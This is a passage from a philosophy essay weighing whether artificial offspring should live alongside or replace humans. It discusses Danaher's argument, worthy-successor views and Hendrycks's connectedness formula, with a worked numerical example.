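Much of the argument depends on the fourth premise. Danaher points out that machines wouldn't need oxygen or food and could survive very long journeys through space. They might pursue science and art without tiring, and nobody would have to go through pregnancy to create them. He thinks shared genes don't matter, because Scheffler's infertility example suggests that we would grieve for the loss of future strangers as well as our own families. But all the strangers in that example are human, so it can't show that being human is unimportant.

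Danaher responds to this kind of doubt by imagining that the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings and that an asteroid will destroy them thirty days after our deaths. He thinks we would feel much the same despair. Perhaps we would, but a widower might be heartbroken to lose his second wife even if he would never have exchanged his first wife for her. Danaher's example shows that we could come to care about artificial offspring, but not whether we should be content for them to replace human ones.

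Danaher also argues that because we can never be certain other people are conscious, we should judge machines as we judge children, by how they behave. But a machine's consciousness is more doubtful than a child's. A child has the same kind of brain as her parents, whereas a machine may cry because its makers trained it on recordings of children crying.

Danaher doesn't want people to stop having children, and he suggests following both paths at once. If humans had a 30 per cent chance of dying out and artificial offspring a 20 per cent chance, and the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. Few people who care about the future would reject that reduction in risk if it had no drawbacks. But one war might destroy both, and the machines might endanger humans, as Danaher acknowledges. He therefore recommends going slowly. His argument supports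 creating artificial offspring to live alongside humans much better than it supports replacing humans with them.

#### An unrelated but admirable AI

Suppose a conscious AI in another galaxy had never read a human book, had worked out its own mathematics and music, and was kinder than most people. We would have good reason to wish it well, but no reason to regard it as a continuation of humanity.

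Finneron-Burns says that, on her account, a world in which intelligent life continues without humans is no better than one in which humans simply go extinct. Her definition doesn't require this, because we can agree that humanity would be over and still think it good that someone was left to enjoy music. Panickssery, despite her loyalty to humanity, thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. She objects to choosing the successor when humans could have gone on living.

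#### Whether survival comes in degrees

These cases don't divide neatly into survival and extinction. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that our concern for others should depend on how much of our own pattern they carry, meaning the memories, relationships and traits that make us who we are. The total to aim at is:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Here w is each being's well-being and c is its connectedness, the share of the pattern it carries. When several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they split the credit for it. Hendrycks applies the formula to individual AIs and people, but we can also try it on humanity as a whole.

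Suppose that half of what makes humanity what it is can pass to machines, such as its science and literature, and that the other half can't, such as family life among beings who are born and grow old. Each human has a well-being of 50 and each machine 90. Because carriers share the credit, each half of the pattern contributes half the average well-being of those who carry it:

| Who exists | From the half machines can carry | From the half only humans carry | Total |
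|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 humans and 900 machines | 43 | 25 | 68 |
| 900 machines | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Living together is the best of the three options, and replacing the humans is the worst, even though the machines are much happier. Adding more humans of average happiness changes nothing, which agrees with Frick's view that valuing humanity doesn't require making as many people as possible. But averaging also has the ugly consequence that the total would rise if the less happy humans disappeared, provided the others carried the same pieces of the pattern.

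The result also depends on how much of humanity can pass to machines. With these numbers of humans and machines, keeping the humans is better only if more than about 7 per cent of the pattern can't pass to machines. A person who thinks everything important about us is already in the library would put the figure near zero, while someone who thinks first of her children would put it much higher.
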